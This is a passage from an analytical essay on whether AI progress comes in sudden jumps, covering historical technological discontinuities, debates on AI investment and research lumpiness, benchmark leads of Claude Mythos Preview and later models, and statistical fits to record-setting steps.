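| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | About 2,250-fold | About 7,000 | 3.9 |

Jumps of far more than five years' progress are fairly common in the historical record, but a five-year jump in AI would be a larger multiple than the step from chemical explosives to the atomic bomb. The comparison is loose, because multiples of temperature, speed and explosive power are not equivalent to multiples of a time horizon.

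### A sudden trillion-dollar project

The same effect appears in an argument about AI spending from around the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, estimated that a secret five-year US AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about a trillion dollars, compared with about $100 million for the largest known projects. If such a project had finished then, spending would have jumped by a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. That would have been a jump of slightly under four years on the trend in computing power at the time, which implies a doubling about every three and a half months. AI Impacts' method wouldn't record even this as a ten-year discontinuity.

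The result depends on the pace of the trend. If computing power doubled every six months, the same project would equal 6.6 years of the trend. The result also depends on how much ordinary projects cost, since a trillion-dollar project costs only 100 times as much as a $10 billion one. And it measures an input, so ten thousand times the spending might raise capability by more or less than four years of the usual combination of spending and better methods would.

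Shah was answering a critic who thought Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines had mostly assumed, rather than argued, that investment wouldn't jump. The critic didn't remember the report examining whether any major actor was secretly running a much larger project or might be open to one, and recalled that several of the historical discontinuities came from sudden increases in investment. Shah agreed that such increases happen but wanted to treat them separately, because a forecaster can estimate directly whether anybody has the money for one. If AI's jumps would have to come from investment, and a large jump in investment looks infeasible, the odds are lower than the historical rate. The critic accepted this and attributed the disagreement to a misreading.

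The critic also questioned the choice of measure. GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as the largest language model before it, yet its accuracy at predicting text seems to have been on trend. It might still have been a jump in writing code or in common-sense reasoning, and a jump in any strategically important ability could matter. This makes some jump more likely than a jump in the ECI, because there are many abilities and only one index. (The critic didn't believe that GPT-3 was such a jump.)

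### Is AI research lumpier than other research?

The economist Robin Hanson argues on his blog Overcoming Bias that AI progress should arrive in many small pieces, as innovation usually does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, had taken AlphaGo Zero as evidence of the opposite, because it discarded all human knowledge of the board game Go and then surpassed the programs that had used it. Hanson replied that one big research gain should hardly change estimates of the overall distribution of gains, just as one big earthquake doesn't change estimates for earthquakes. He said two in a row would be stronger evidence.

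This is right for earthquakes because seismologists have recorded so many, but one large jump could change an estimate based on 12 frontier steps.

Hanson also proposed using citations to test whether a field's progress comes in unusually large pieces. Important advances get more citations, so such a field should have an unusually unequal distribution of citations. But an article in *Science* that he quotes found that the distributions for most disciplines lie on the same curve once each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field and year. He predicted, but did not show, that recent work in machine learning would follow the same pattern. He suggested that data on the value of patents might be a more direct test.

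Even if the prediction is correct, it has a weakness that Hanson himself noticed. Citations might depend on a paper's rank in its field rather than on the size of its advance. The best paper of the year would then get about the same share of attention whether it was a modest improvement or a revolution, and all fields would look equally lumpy. Hanson considers this unlikely. One of his readers objected with the example of the first atomic bomb. The many small advances behind it added nothing to the maximum yield of a nuclear device until together they raised it from zero to 22 kilotons of TNT. Small advances in knowledge can add up to a sudden advance in what a technology does, which is what the frontier steps measure.

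The shape of the tail is uncertain for citations too. The *Science* article draws a lognormal curve through the citation data, while Newman treats citations as an example of a power law.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Among recent AI models, the best candidate for a jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) compares it with earlier Claude models on the company's own version of the ECI, which adds many internal benchmarks, so the scores can't be compared directly with Epoch's. Anthropic fitted one slope to its earlier record-setting models and another to the later ones, and found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where it placed the break.

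The highest ratio, 4.3, led to a claim that Anthropic had made more than eight months of progress in two, which is 4.3 times two months. That ratio puts the break at Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so the later slope depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview. The jump looks smaller in the scores themselves, which rose from about 153 for Opus 4.6 to 161 for Mythos Preview, as read off Anthropic's chart. Anthropic later reported that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above a line fitted to the models up to Opus 4.6. That line rose 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was five months ahead of the trend. The full 8-point rise equals about seven months of that trend, made up of those five months and the two months between the releases.

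The size of the lead is also uncertain. Few benchmarks are hard enough to separate models at that level, and Anthropic reports that the error bars are large and that another reasonable choice of benchmarks could raise or lower the score. The company attributes the gain to particular advances its human researchers made without much help from AI. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, offers the simpler explanation that Mythos is larger than its predecessors and Anthropic had worked out how to train a model of that size usefully.

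The result depends even more on whether the model is compared with Anthropic's earlier models or with the whole field. According to thezvi, the writer Ramez Naam converted Mythos Preview's score to Epoch's public scale and found that the model broke Anthropic's trend but not the trend across all companies. Earlier Claude models had scored well below OpenAI's on the index, and this one was narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed whether the analysis was meaningful. Thezvi accepts it but thinks Mythos Preview should be compared with earlier Claude models, because whatever made them score badly on the index probably still applies.

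That is a good argument for predicting Anthropic's next model, but estimating the odds of an N-year jump requires a comparison with the best model from any company. Claude Fable 5 is the only Claude model among the reasoning models that set records. It came out two months after the Mythos announcement and scores about the same as Mythos Preview on Anthropic's index. On Epoch's index, it beat the previous record by 0.77 points, or less than three weeks of progress at the trend rate. A company that is catching up can improve greatly on its own best model while barely raising the overall record.

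Later models give some evidence about whether the gain lasted. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos announcement, was back almost exactly on the old line, according to thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5, a smaller model, reached 162.1 in July and was the first Opus model on the higher Mythos line, so the jump wasn't a one-off. But if Anthropic's scale stayed the same, the old line would have risen by about 4 points between April and July while the company's best score rose by only about one, shrinking the lead over the old line from almost 6 points to about 3. That looks more like scatter around a fixed line than a shock that permanently raises the total, although one episode isn't enough to tell which it was.

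### A larger jump on a narrower measure

Mythos Preview was further ahead in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a separate index and puts the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. These benchmarks mostly test whether a model can exploit a known software weakness. An earlier version of Mythos Preview scored close to GPT-5.5, so the size of the jump depends partly on which version is used.

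Finding new weaknesses is a different skill, and the evidence for a jump there is harder to interpret. Across 21 organisations, publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in credits for the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same bugs with as much spending, so this may be a jump in investment, which Shah wanted to count separately. On curl, a code library that other AI tools had already checked thoroughly, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability.

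Benchmarks make some AI progress look more sudden than it is. According to thezvi, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an AI that starts with an IQ of 100 and gains one point a year. On a test made only of tasks that require an IQ of 120, it will score 0% for two decades and then jump to 100%. Alexander considers the hacking progress mostly continuous, and notes that scores on one cyber benchmark rose from 17% to 100% over eighteen months. Thezvi replies that sometimes the tasks above a threshold are the ones that matter, in which case the practical effect is sudden. For example, an aeroplane that can fly only half the distance across the Atlantic is no use for crossing it.

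### Records since June 2026

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was close to the trend. Epoch's trend line predicted a score of 165.3 for its release date, and the model's published scores are 166 and 167. That puts it at most about six weeks ahead of the trend and well inside the prediction band, which ran up to 170.8.

The latest record is further ahead of the baseline trend. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* page lists 173 as the best score of any model, close to the 174 reported for Claude Fable 5.2. The trend doesn't reach 173 until March 2027, so a model with that score in the autumn of 2026 would be four to six months early.

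Part of this lead may come from a change in the scale. The same page lists a score of 160 for an OpenAI model released on 5 March 2026. In the September edition, the highest score for that date was 158.55, for GPT-5.4 Pro. Since Epoch fixes GPT-5 at 150, the newer edition seems to stretch distances above 150 by about a sixth. Undoing the stretch would lower 173 to roughly 170 and reduce the lead to between one and three months. It would also make the step from GPT-6 Astra to Claude Fable 5.2 smaller than the 8 points in the raw scores.

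Older jumps look larger when the yardstick is the slower trend of their own time. Epoch's estimate for the period before April 2024 was 8.3 points a year. The rough scores for GPT-3.5 put it 8.7 points above the previous record in 2022, which is slightly more than a year of progress at that rate. GPT-4's gain of 7.2 points a year later was worth about ten months. By AI Impacts' method, which subtracts the time that had passed, GPT-4 wouldn't be a discontinuity at all, since it came a year after GPT-3.5. But it then led the index for roughly a year, and Epoch AI reports that no later model has led for even a third as long. (The second-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months.)

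The largest jump in any AI measure is probably still the four- or five-year jump in computer chess. AI Impacts also examined AlexNet, the neural network that made a famous advance in image recognition in 2012, and found no ten-year discontinuity, though it had only two earlier years of competition results for comparison.

### What jumps of this size can test

Taken at face value, a frontier step of 8 points is about as large as any on record, and the curves fitted to the 12 steps give different odds of a step that large.

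| Distribution fitted to the 12 steps | Step of at least 8 points, per step | At least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 in 14,000 | 0.05% |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1 in 280 | 2% |
| Power law, exponent 2.48 | 1 in 61 | 11% |
| Lognormal | 1 in 30 | 21% |

Steps of this size count heavily against the Gaussian and somewhat against the Student-t, but they are unsurprising under the lognormal and the power law. The older steps of 7 to 9 points support the same conclusion, though their scores come from a different edition.

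These steps don't test the curves above 9 points. For example, adding an exponential cutoff of 20 points to the power law makes a five-year jump about 30 times less likely but lowers the probability of an 8-point step only from 1.6% to 1.2%. It would take hundreds of records to tell 1.6% from 1.2%.
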